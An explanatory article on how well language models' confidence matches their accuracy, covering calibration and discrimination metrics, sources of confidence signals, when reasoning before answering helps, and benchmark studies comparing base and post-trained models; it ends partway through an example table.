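# Calibration of language models and why they fail to know when they need to think before answering

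## Calibration, and what it means for a question to need thought

A large language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time. Its wrong answers often read as smoothly as its right ones, so it helps to have a measure of confidence with each answer. Calibration is the agreement between that confidence and accuracy. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. Meteorologists developed ways to score probability forecasts on this basis half a century ago, and language model researchers have borrowed some of their tools.

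Confidence is also useful in models that can write out reasoning before they answer. Reasoning takes time and money, and many questions do not need it. A model with a good estimate of its own reliability could answer those questions immediately and reason only about the rest. Current models do this unevenly. A common failure is to give a wrong answer immediately, with full confidence, to a question the same model gets right when it writes a few lines of reasoning first.

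### From predicting text to answering questions

Language models are first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. An algorithm adjusts the model so that it assigns high probability to each token that actually comes next in a large body of text, given the tokens before it. At every point, the model outputs a list of probabilities, one for each token in its vocabulary. To produce text, a program picks a token from the list, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

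A model that has had only this training is a base model. It continues text, so after a question it may produce an answer or another question, as if continuing a quiz. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on examples of good replies, on people's preferences between replies, or with rewards for answers that a checker marks as correct.

The assistant can then give a direct answer, with no written reasoning before it, or write out its reasoning first, which is called thinking or chain of thought.

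Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer does more computation when it writes out its reasoning. It passes its input through a fixed number of layers, 28 in the small open model Qwen-2.5-7B, and each pass produces one token. Each layer does many operations in parallel, but it can build only on the results of earlier layers. To answer 17 × 24 − 389 directly with 19, the model must finish the multiplication in early enough layers to leave later ones for the subtraction, and it has the same number of layers for a hard sum as for an easy one. If it first writes "17 × 24 = 408", the 408 becomes part of the input to the next pass, and the model can use all its layers for the subtraction. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that written tokens are the only path by which information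 from a transformer's later layers gets back to its earlier ones.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) bound the number of serial steps a transformer can perform, meaning steps that each need the result of the one before. Without written reasoning, the number of layers sets the limit, and writing T intermediate tokens raises it to T. They proved that with T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, can compute with T gates. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that a transformer can do slightly more if the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input's length, and gains a clear new ability if it grows in proportion to the length, at least under standard conjectures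 in complexity theory.

Theorems of this kind describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they do not identify which everyday questions are too deep for a single pass. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) calculated that one such bound would start to apply to Qwen-2.5-7B only when the number of tokens in the prompt has more than 10³⁴ digits. A single pass is also not very shallow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put an upper bound of 11,662 on the number of elementary serial operations that Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, can perform between one token and the next.

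Experiments are a better guide to which questions need thought. Kurtulush gave three open models the same questions twice, once with an output limit too short for any working (32 tokens for arithmetic word problems) and once with room to reason. On two sets of maths problems, accuracy rose by 54 to 68 percentage points with room to reason; Qwen-2.5-7B went from 23% to 91% on the word problems. On two multiple-choice tests that mostly call for knowledge, accuracy rose by 0 to 4.6 points, though the models may have seen some of those questions in training. On a programming test, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 29 points lower with reasoning than without, while a larger model from the same family scored 23 points higher.

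Whether a question needs thought depends on the model as well as the question. It needs thought when the model is much more likely to be right after thinking than when it answers directly. The difference between the two probabilities is the gain from thinking, and whether that gain is worthwhile depends on how much time and compute the thinking takes.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model answers n questions and attaches to answer i a confidence pᵢ between 0 and 1. Let cᵢ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model is calibrated if, for every value p, the answers with confidence p are right a fraction p of the time. In a finite test few answers share exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort the answers into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

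ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, accₘ is the fraction of them that are right, and confₘ is their mean confidence. Zero is the best possible value.

The Brier score does without bins and averages the squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − cᵢ)²

A lower score is again better. If an answer has a true chance q of being right, a confidence of p gives an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest at p = q. A model therefore cannot improve its expected score by reporting a confidence above or below q.

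Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what random confidence would achieve. Psychologists call discrimination in people metacognitive sensitivity, and a person can have it without being calibrated, as Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) explain in the survey *Metacognition in LLMs*.

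Three imaginary models show how the measures come apart. Each answers the same 100 questions and gets 60 right.

| Model | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on every question | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| B | 60% on every question | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| C | 90% on 50 questions (45 right), 30% on the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

All of Model A's answers fall in one bin, with a mean confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.6, so its ECE is 0.30. Its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. Model B's answers also fall in one bin, but its confidence matches its accuracy, so its ECE is 0. Its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Model C's answers fall in two bins, and confidence matches accuracy in both, so its ECE is also 0. Its Brier score is (45 × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9² + 15 × 0.7² + 35 × 0.3²) / 100 = 0.15. There are 60 × 40 = 2,400 ways to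 pair one of Model C's right answers with one of its wrong answers. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 of these pairs, and another 750 are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400 = 0.81.

Each model can use its confidence to decide when to think, by thinking only about questions where its confidence is below a cutoff. Model B has the same confidence on all 100 questions, so any cutoff makes it think about all of them or none. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which questions need thought, no better than Model A's. With a cutoff of 50%, Model C thinks about 50 questions, which include 35 of its 40 errors. It thinks unnecessarily about 15 questions it had already answered correctly, and it misses 5 errors.

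Model B's 60% is true as far as it goes. It is the average of the 90% and the 30% that Model C tells apart, and ECE does not register the difference. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, give the same warning about any model that always reports its average accuracy. A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 makes the loss visible:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

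Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Resolution is how widely accuracy varies from one confidence level to another, and uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three models). Model A's score is 0.09 − 0 + 0.24, Model B's is 0 − 0 + 0.24, and Model C's is 0 − 0.09 + 0.24. Real models can resemble Model B. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) applied the decomposition to small open models. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among sampled answers but half the resolution, because the stated values, once recalibrated, clustered near the models' average accuracy.

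Poor calibration is also much easier to repair than poor discrimination. Subtracting 30 points from every confidence that Model A gives turns it into Model B. The ECE falls from 0.30 to 0, but AUROC doesn't change. AUROC stays the same under any correction that keeps the answers in the same order, as Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* about the rescaling they apply to several models' probabilities. Such a correction therefore can't turn Model B into Model C.

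Without calibration, even a model with perfect discrimination can't rely on a confidence cutoff chosen in advance. A model that gives 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, but a rule such as "think when confidence is below 70%" would never make it think. Someone would first have to find the right cutoff using questions with known answers.

### Where to look for confidence

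The formulas take the confidence pᵢ as given. Researchers get it from one of four sources, and the choice makes a large difference.

Token probabilities are the most immediate measure of a model's confidence. For multiple-choice questions, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses the model's next-token probabilities at the answer position. Longer answers require combining the probabilities of several tokens, and Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use the geometric mean so that an answer does not score low just for being long. The weakness is that token probabilities measure how likely a particular wording is. A model may split its probability between "Paris", "It is Paris" and "The capital is Paris", so each phrase gets a modest probability even though all three name the same city.

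Measuring agreement among sampled answers avoids this problem. A researcher runs the model on the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often the same answer appears. For free text, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) groups the samples by meaning and computes their semantic entropy, −Σ P(g) log P(g), where P(g) is the probability of group g. Lower entropy means higher confidence. Ten samples take about ten times as much compute as one answer. More fundamentally, agreement measures only how consistent the answers are, so a mistake that the model makes every time receives high confidence.

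The model can also state its confidence as a number, such as 73%, or hedge in words. This requires no access to the model's internals, so it can be used even with commercial models that return only text. But the number is itself generated text, and it depends on how the request is phrased. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence once on a scale from 0 to 100 and once as a choice among five labels, and the two sets of replies barely correlated (0.13).

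A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from just before the model writes anything, with labels recording whether it went on to succeed. What a probe measures depends on its labels. The probes of Ghosh and colleagues predict whether sampled answers will disagree with one another, which is different from whether they are wrong.

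Some disagreement among the four follows from these definitions. If a model has absorbed a popular misconception, its sampled answers will agree and its token probabilities will be high, while a probe trained on correctness may still flag the answer as wrong. Other disagreement comes from the text before the answer. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only that text. The average token score rose from 0.15 after a bare question to 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of their 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change alone reversed which of token probability and stated confidence had the lower ECE.

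Evidence also suggests that stated confidence and token probabilities reflect different parts of one internal state. Across four models, Kumaran and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between stated confidence and confidence from token probabilities. They then trained probes on Gemma 3 27B's activations at the last token before the answer. The probes predicted both measures fairly well, and adding one measure to the activations barely improved predictions of the other. They call the two measures lossy readouts of a richer representation.

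*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, traces where a model's stated confidence comes from. In Gemma, information about confidence collects at the position just after the answer, before any request for a rating appears, and the model retrieves it later to write the number. This information explains a good part of stated confidence that token probabilities do not. Models can still report their confidence badly. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites measurements in which assistants of 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong, while probes on the same questions reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8.

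A stated number could also match the internal signal and still be a poor guide to accuracy, if the signal itself were off. Liu and colleagues use "faithful calibration" to mean agreement between expressed and internal uncertainty. "Calibration" alone always means agreement with accuracy.

### Three questions about being right

A signal may be well calibrated and discriminate well but still not show when to think, because "the chance of being right" can refer to three different events.

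Direct-answer confidence is the model's estimate of how likely its direct answer is to be right. Pre-thinking confidence is its estimate, made before thinking, of how likely it would be to answer correctly after thinking. Post-thinking confidence is its estimate, made after writing out its reasoning and answer, of how likely that answer is to be right.

Finlay and colleagues write the last two as different probabilities. Let x be the question, z the reasoning, ŷ the answer, and c = 1 the event that the answer is right. Pre-thinking confidence estimates P(c = 1 | x), averaged over all the reasoning and answers the model might produce. Post-thinking confidence estimates P(c = 1 | x, z, ŷ), for the one attempt it produced. If a model solves a certain problem on 7 attempts out of 10, the right confidence before thinking is 0.7 on every attempt, including the three that will fail. After thinking,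 the right confidence is high for an attempt whose result passed a check and low for one that ended in a contradiction.

Mode selection is the model's choice, before it writes any reasoning, between answering directly and thinking first. It depends on the first two questions together. Suppose the true chances for three example questions are as follows.

| Question | Right with a direct answer | Right after thinking | Gain from thinking |
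|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France | 99% | 99% | 0 points |
| A five-step sum | 20% | 95% | 75 points |
| The birthplace of an obscure poet | 20% | 22% | 2 points |

Even when well calibrated, direct-answer confidence is 20% for both the sum and the poet's birthplace, so a model that thinks whenever this confidence falls below a threshold will reason at length about a birthplace it never learned. Pre-thinking confidence is high for both the sum and the capital of France, since the model will probably get both right if it thinks. Only the difference between pre-thinking and direct-answer confidence identifies the sum as the question that needs thought. Post-thinking confidence comes too late for this decision, though it can still help decide whether to show the answer, try again or pass the question to a person.

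Token probabilities from a direct answer and agreement among several direct answers are evidence only about the direct answer. Repeated attempts with full reasoning estimate the chance of success after thinking, and Lugoloobi and colleagues use this method for research, with 5 or 50 attempts per question. It isn't useful for deciding whether to think, because the model has to think first. The remaining sources of confidence, a stated number and a probe, can each target any of the three events, depending on when the model states the number and which outcomes the probe is trained on.

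Pre-thinking confidence may be the hardest of the three to read with little computation, since it concerns reasoning the model has not yet done. In the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the AUROC of Lugoloobi and colleagues' linear probes for success on maths fell from 0.78 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.64 at the highest, while the model's accuracy rose from 87% to 92%. A non-linear probe reached 0.76 at the highest setting, which suggests that much of the information was still there in a form less accessible to linear probes.

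## Measuring whether a model knows how reliable it is

A researcher can measure how well a model estimates its chance of being right by picking questions with known answers, settling on one way to ask for its confidence, grading the answers, plotting accuracy against confidence, and reporting both calibration and discrimination. Each step involves a choice that changes the result, and some choices can make the same model look overconfident in one test and underconfident in another.

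### Choosing the questions

Whether a model looks overconfident can depend on question difficulty alone. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave six sets of questions to 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. On all but one set, each model reasoned briefly, answered, and stated the probability that it was right. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%.

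That average conceals a split. On science trivia and on reading questions from the SAT, ten of the 11 models were underconfident. On logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, seven of the 11 were overconfident by more than 25 points. Four of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Science trivia: right | Science trivia: confidence | Logic puzzles: right | Logic puzzles: confidence |
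|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 92% | 36% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 97% | 92% | 42% | 81% |
| GPT-o3 | 98% | 83% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% | 95% | 97% | 98% |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-o3 stated almost the same confidence on the same puzzles, 81% and 82%, but one was right 42% of the time and the other 97%. How hard a set of questions is depends on the model answering them.

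Trivia and logic puzzles differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test, LifeEval, in which the type of question stays the same. A typical item tells the model that an American man has lived to at least 25, and asks for a guess at his age at death and the probability that the guess is within 5 years of the truth. The margin can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Life tables from the US Social Security Administration give the actual probability for any guess:

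P = Σᵢ Sᵢ × qᵢ, summed over ages i from k − r to k + r

Here k is the guessed age, r is the margin, Sᵢ is the chance that someone who has reached the stated age survives to age i, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. The researchers can therefore compare the model's confidence with a known probability, rather than with a single right or wrong outcome as in an ordinary test.

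With a margin of 1 year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, and the actual probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%. In the 1970s, psychologists described the same pattern in people, now called the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy estimate of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy when questions get harder. Here accuracy fell by 82 points between the easiest and hardest margins, and confidence fell by only 46.

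Because of this effect, any single figure for overconfidence depends on the mix of questions. If a test used one third 1-year items and two thirds 20-year items, these models' average confidence would almost exactly match their average accuracy, at about 65%, even though confidence and accuracy would differ widely on each kind of item.

The five reasoning models in the study did much better on LifeEval than the six chat models. Their average ECE was 0.037, against 0.150, and their stated confidence correlated at 0.94 with the actual probability, against 0.48. Some of this advantage may come from memorisation, since the life tables are public. Another model, acting as judge, found strong signs of recalled table values in more than 70% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of GPT-o3's. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed such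 signs in only one answer and still had an ECE of 0.040. The hard-easy effect also remained among answers with no sign of memorised values.

In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found that the stated confidence of somewhat newer models was also persistently too high. They tested 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 38 tasks divided into standard and hard.

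Some benchmarks select questions because models fail them. For Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, contributors could submit an exact-answer question only if several leading models had failed it. On the leaderboard of August 2025, the best model answered 25% of the questions correctly, and calibration errors ranged from 34 to 89 points. This measure resembles ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them. The selection favours questions with a plausible wrong answer, so these errors probably exaggerate how overconfident the same models were on everyday questions. A test that covers several levels of difficulty and reports each one separately avoids much of this problem.

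### Asking before, during or after the attempt

The timing of the question determines which of the three chances of being right a model's number refers to. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models beforehand how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks in a single attempt. They told the models not to solve the tasks while estimating, and had them try the tasks in a separate run. They also turned thinking off, because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the task in its hidden reasoning before giving a number. The estimates are therefore direct-answer confidence, though the models gave them in advance.

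Every model overestimated its success rate, even though the models were told that failing after predicting success would be a very costly mistake. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, so their estimates carried some information about which tasks they could do. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to discriminate better. The researchers found no such trend among the Llama or GPT models.

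In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts, one after another, which it could accept or decline. A correct solution earned $1 and an incorrect one lost $1. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half, as a perfect predictor would. Its profits rose, although its AUROC did not improve and its stated confidence fell only a little. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and made roughly no profit.

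In nearly all cases, a model's decisions followed a cutoff in its own stated confidence, which is decent evidence that stated confidence has some connection to behavior. Looking at the cutoff also separates trouble telling tasks apart from a badly set cutoff, two faults that a profit figure would mix together. Sonnet 3.5 could already tell the tasks apart to some extent, and it earned more once it used a stricter cutoff.

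In the third experiment, ten model configurations worked on about 500 real software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, with up to 70 tool calls for each bug, and estimated their chance of success after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the task. Discrimination was significantly better after the work than at the first step in only four of the ten configurations. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting value, because they quickly became confident about the bugs they would fix and then slowly became confident about the others too. Reflecting on the finished work restored some of the lost discrimination.

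Reasoning models did no better than the others in this experiment, although they led on LifeEval. The tasks may explain the difference, because a few lines of reasoning can produce the probability itself on LifeEval, while on a software bug they produce a patch that may not work. Barkan and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which many models were more overconfident after answering than before. One is probably the study Bittel describes in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*. In that study, both people and four language models overestimated how well they would do at trivia, at predicting football games and Academy Awards, and at a drawing game.

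Thinking also makes token probabilities a poor measure of confidence. If the reasoning ends with "therefore the answer should be C", the model will give the token C a very high probability in its answer, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Michael and colleagues had planned to compare token probabilities with stated confidence, but found that this effect made the comparison hard to interpret.

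### The wording, and whose answer it is

Asking a model about something other than its confidence can give a better signal of its reliability. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had models answer a question and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including confidence, the effort the task took and their ability to do it. The best scale for each model, usually effort or ability, had an average AUROC 7 to 10 points higher than confidence. Choosing the best scale after seeing the results inflates that gain somewhat. But effort also added information to statistical models that already included confidence, and it was most useful on tasks that need reasoning, where confidence did worst by comparison.

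The chat format, which labels each part of a conversation as the user's or the assistant's, also affects a model's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave models a question and an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's. They measured confidence in three ways. For P(True), they asked whether the answer was correct and read the probability of the token "true". For the other two, they asked for a percentage or for a phrase from "very low" to "very high".

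The table shows how many points higher confidence was, on average, when the answer appeared as the model's own. The first four rows are averages over six open models.

| Questions | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice in 57 subjects | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU without the answer options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| GSM8K, arithmetic word problems | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
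| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 only | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

Calibration was also better when the answer was attributed to the user. On MMLU, average ECE was lower by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on how the researchers asked. Anyone can easily apply this correction by pasting a model's answer into a new message and asking about it there. The improvement is somewhat surprising because assistants tend to agree with users, which would raise confidence in the answer rather than lower it.

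Some details of the study's design limit the conclusions it supports. On multiple-choice questions, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options in turn, so most of the answers presented as the model's own were wrong ones it might never have chosen. The two prompts also differ in wording as well as in where the answer appears. When asking for a percentage, one says "your answer" and the other "the answer". Moving the answer to the user's turn also only partly corrects overconfidence. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but it came to between 135% and 243% with the answer in the user's turn, and between 198% and 315% with it in the assistant's. The study measured ECE, the Brier score and average confidence, so it doesn't establish how much AUROC improves.

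The effect may also have influenced the results of the study by Michael and colleagues. One of their six sets consists of prepared answers, about half of them false, which they presented to each model as its own. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence in these answers was 96%, though only 52% were right. GPT-o3's average confidence was 54%.

A model's stated confidence depends so much on how a researcher asks for it that the figure means little without the exact prompt. Training can improve the confidence figures models state, but comparing a model before and after training requires using the same prompt both times.

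### Marking the answers

A model's ECE depends on which of its confidence values are scored. Michael and colleagues scored only the model's confidence in the option it favoured, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored its confidence in every option. Under the second method, a model could improve its score by giving low confidence to obviously wrong options. ECE figures from the two studies are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

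The questions and replies that a study excludes also affect its results. Michael and colleagues kept only questions to which all 11 models had given a usable reply, which cut the LSAT set from 230 puzzles to 86. They also left out 54 replies in which a model hedged with words like "maybe", because their plan had no rule for scoring them. In those replies, the model may have shown good judgement about its own reliability.

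Most tests mark one answer per question, but a model that samples its tokens at random can be right on one run and wrong on the next. A model with a 99% chance of being right on each attempt has only a 37% chance of being right 100 times in a row. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports on a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%.

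Luck on a single attempt also limits how high AUROC can go. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time on half the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, and states those probabilities exactly. Its confidence could not be more accurate, but its AUROC would be only 0.8, because it gets some of the 20% questions right and some of the 80% questions wrong. Running each question several times and comparing confidence with the success rate removes most of this noise. Michael and colleagues instead set the sampling temperature to zero for every model but one, which makes the model pick its most likely token each time. This removes most of the variation between runs, but many users never see a model at that setting.

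### Drawing the reliability diagram

A reliability diagram has one point for each bin of answers, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. The model is overconfident where points fall below the diagonal and underconfident where they fall above it. The diagram shows the direction of the error, which ECE leaves out. For example, it can show that a model is overconfident at 90% confidence and underconfident at 60%.

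Each bin needs enough answers to measure its accuracy reliably. If 86 questions fall evenly into ten bins, each bin has about nine answers. When the true accuracy is 80%, chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy of such a bin by about 13 points, so even a perfectly calibrated model would seem to have a sizeable ECE. Measuring an accuracy of about 90% to within 3 points requires nearly 400 answers in a bin.

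Stated confidence is also difficult to bin because models tend to give round numbers. On LifeEval, 91% of the chat models' figures were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% for the reasoning models. Many answers therefore fall exactly on the border between two bins, and the ECE can change depending on which bin they go into. Michael and colleagues put answers with exactly 100% confidence in a separate bin, which keeps them apart from answers with 95% confidence.

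AUROC belongs next to the diagram, since even Model B's single point would lie exactly on the diagonal. Showing the number of answers in each bin makes such a case easy to spot. A good report also gives accuracy and average confidence for each level of difficulty.

### Why an average does not certify one answer

When a model gives an answer with 76% confidence, whether that one answer is right or wrong can't show that the 76% was mistaken. Only the accuracy of a group of answers can show that, and the result depends on which answers are in the group.

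In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) used a separate predictor to estimate how likely each answer from the small open model Qwen3-8B was to be right. They corrected the predictor so that it was calibrated within each topic. Among computer-security answers that it rated between 70% and 80%, the average rating was 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were right, so this bin would look nearly perfect in a reliability diagram. They then divided the bin by what the model had written while thinking. When the model had considered several plausible answers, only 50.0% of its final answers were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest. Both groups had an average rating of about 76%, which was far too high for the first group and too low for the second.

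Their remedy is multicalibration, which requires calibration within each of many overlapping groups. When they added groups based on the reasoning to those based on topic, the Brier score fell by between 4.5% and 15.0% across four benchmarks. Making the groups smaller would bring the rating closer to the true chance of a correct answer on each question, but eventually each group would contain too few test answers to check calibration. *Latent Confidence Alignment for LLM Self-Assessment* (2026) similarly criticizes ECE and the Brier score because adding up errors over a whole test makes variation between items hard to see.

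Asking a model the same question many times gives its success rate on that question, but only if someone already knows the right answer. For a new question from a user, the best available evidence is how the model did on similar questions, and the Qwen3-8B example shows that questions may not be similar enough even when they share a topic and the model is equally confident. This matters because the model has to decide for each question whether to answer directly or think first.

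### The frontier models of late 2026

The studies of stated confidence described above stop at models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For stronger and newer models, a less direct measure is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions in business, law, health, science and other fields. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and declining leaves the score unchanged. The net score runs from −100 to 100. If a model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so it should answer when p is above 50% and decline otherwise.

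Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum effort setting, has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions and declined or only partly answered about 9%. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to a little more than half.

Artificial Analysis calls that share the hallucination rate. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest, at 4%. A low rate alone is not evidence of self-knowledge, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next lowest rate, at 8%, and before the latest revision Artificial Analysis listed another small model, MiniCPM5-1B, in first place with 1%. The net score avoids giving the best result to a model that always declines, since that model gets 0, but a model can also raise its net score by knowing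 more.

Net scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0. Before the revision of October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. The revision removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so Fable 5.2 scored its 67 on a harder test. Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the older questions correctly, which together with its net score implies a hallucination rate of about 73%, compared with about 57% for Fable 5.2. The improvement therefore seems to come partly from better judgement about when to decline, though the change of questions makes this uncertain.

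The benchmark doesn't record stated confidence, so it can't be used to compute an ECE or draw a reliability diagram. It tests only one cutoff, at 50%, and a model could handle that well but still confuse 70% with 95%.

### Base models and assistants

Two older reports shaped expectations about which models should do well on such tests. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also introduced P(True) and trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy and that post-training made the match worse.

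Both reports left open whether post-training itself or the chat format that comes with it worsened calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two by testing six open models in three conditions: before post-training, after it without the chat format, and after it with the chat format. On MMLU, post-training alone raised average ECE by 0.131, and the chat format added another 0.027. Accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points in total. The increase in ECE varied widely between models, with Llama 3.1 70B going from 0.06 to 0.11 and Gemma 3 4B from 0.06 to 0.42.

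How the researchers read the confidence made as much difference as the training. These are the average ECEs on MMLU, counting the confidence in every option:

| Source of confidence | Base model | Post-trained, in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each option's letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated phrase | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |

Post-trained models did worse in every row, which supports the common view that overconfidence grows in later training. But the base models' good calibration was mostly in their token probabilities. When researchers asked the base models for a percentage, those percentages had a higher ECE than the post-trained models' token probabilities. Other researchers have since extended the result for base models from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers, but that evidence also concerns the probabilities of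 what a model writes. A base model has not been trained to report its own reliability, and the figures give little reason to think that it can.

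## What next-token training teaches a model about its own answers

Nobody trains base models to be calibrated, but the ones Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested had token probabilities that closely matched their accuracy on multiple-choice questions. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also describes base models as reasonably well calibrated on such questions, and *SupportCal* (2026) found them generally better calibrated than their post-trained versions on a test of medical knowledge. This calibration probably comes from the loss that next-token training minimises. The same explanation predicts that calibration should fail in some cases, including reasoning.

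### Why log loss rewards calibration

Next-token training adjusts a model to lower its log loss. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the loss at that point is −log p. With natural logarithms, that is 0.11 for a probability of 90%, 0.69 for 50% and 4.6 for 1%, so confident mistakes are expensive. Suppose a certain token comes next in a fraction q of similar contexts, and the model gives it probability p in all of them. The average loss from predicting whether it comes next is

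−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = q. Statisticians call a loss with this property proper, and the Brier score is another example. The losses on the tokens of a reply add up to the log loss on the whole reply, so the same pressure acts on the probabilities of whole answers.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A model puts 70% of its probability on one answer to each question in a large group, but those answers are right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability away from the favoured answer on every question would lower the model's loss. Training should already have made such an easy improvement, so a well-trained base model should not be miscalibrated in this way.

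Here is what the change would do to one question, the capital of Australia, with invented numbers:

| Reply | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra." | 49% | 42% |
| "The capital is Canberra." | 21% | 18% |
| "Sydney." | 21% | 28% |
| "The capital is Sydney." | 9% | 12% |

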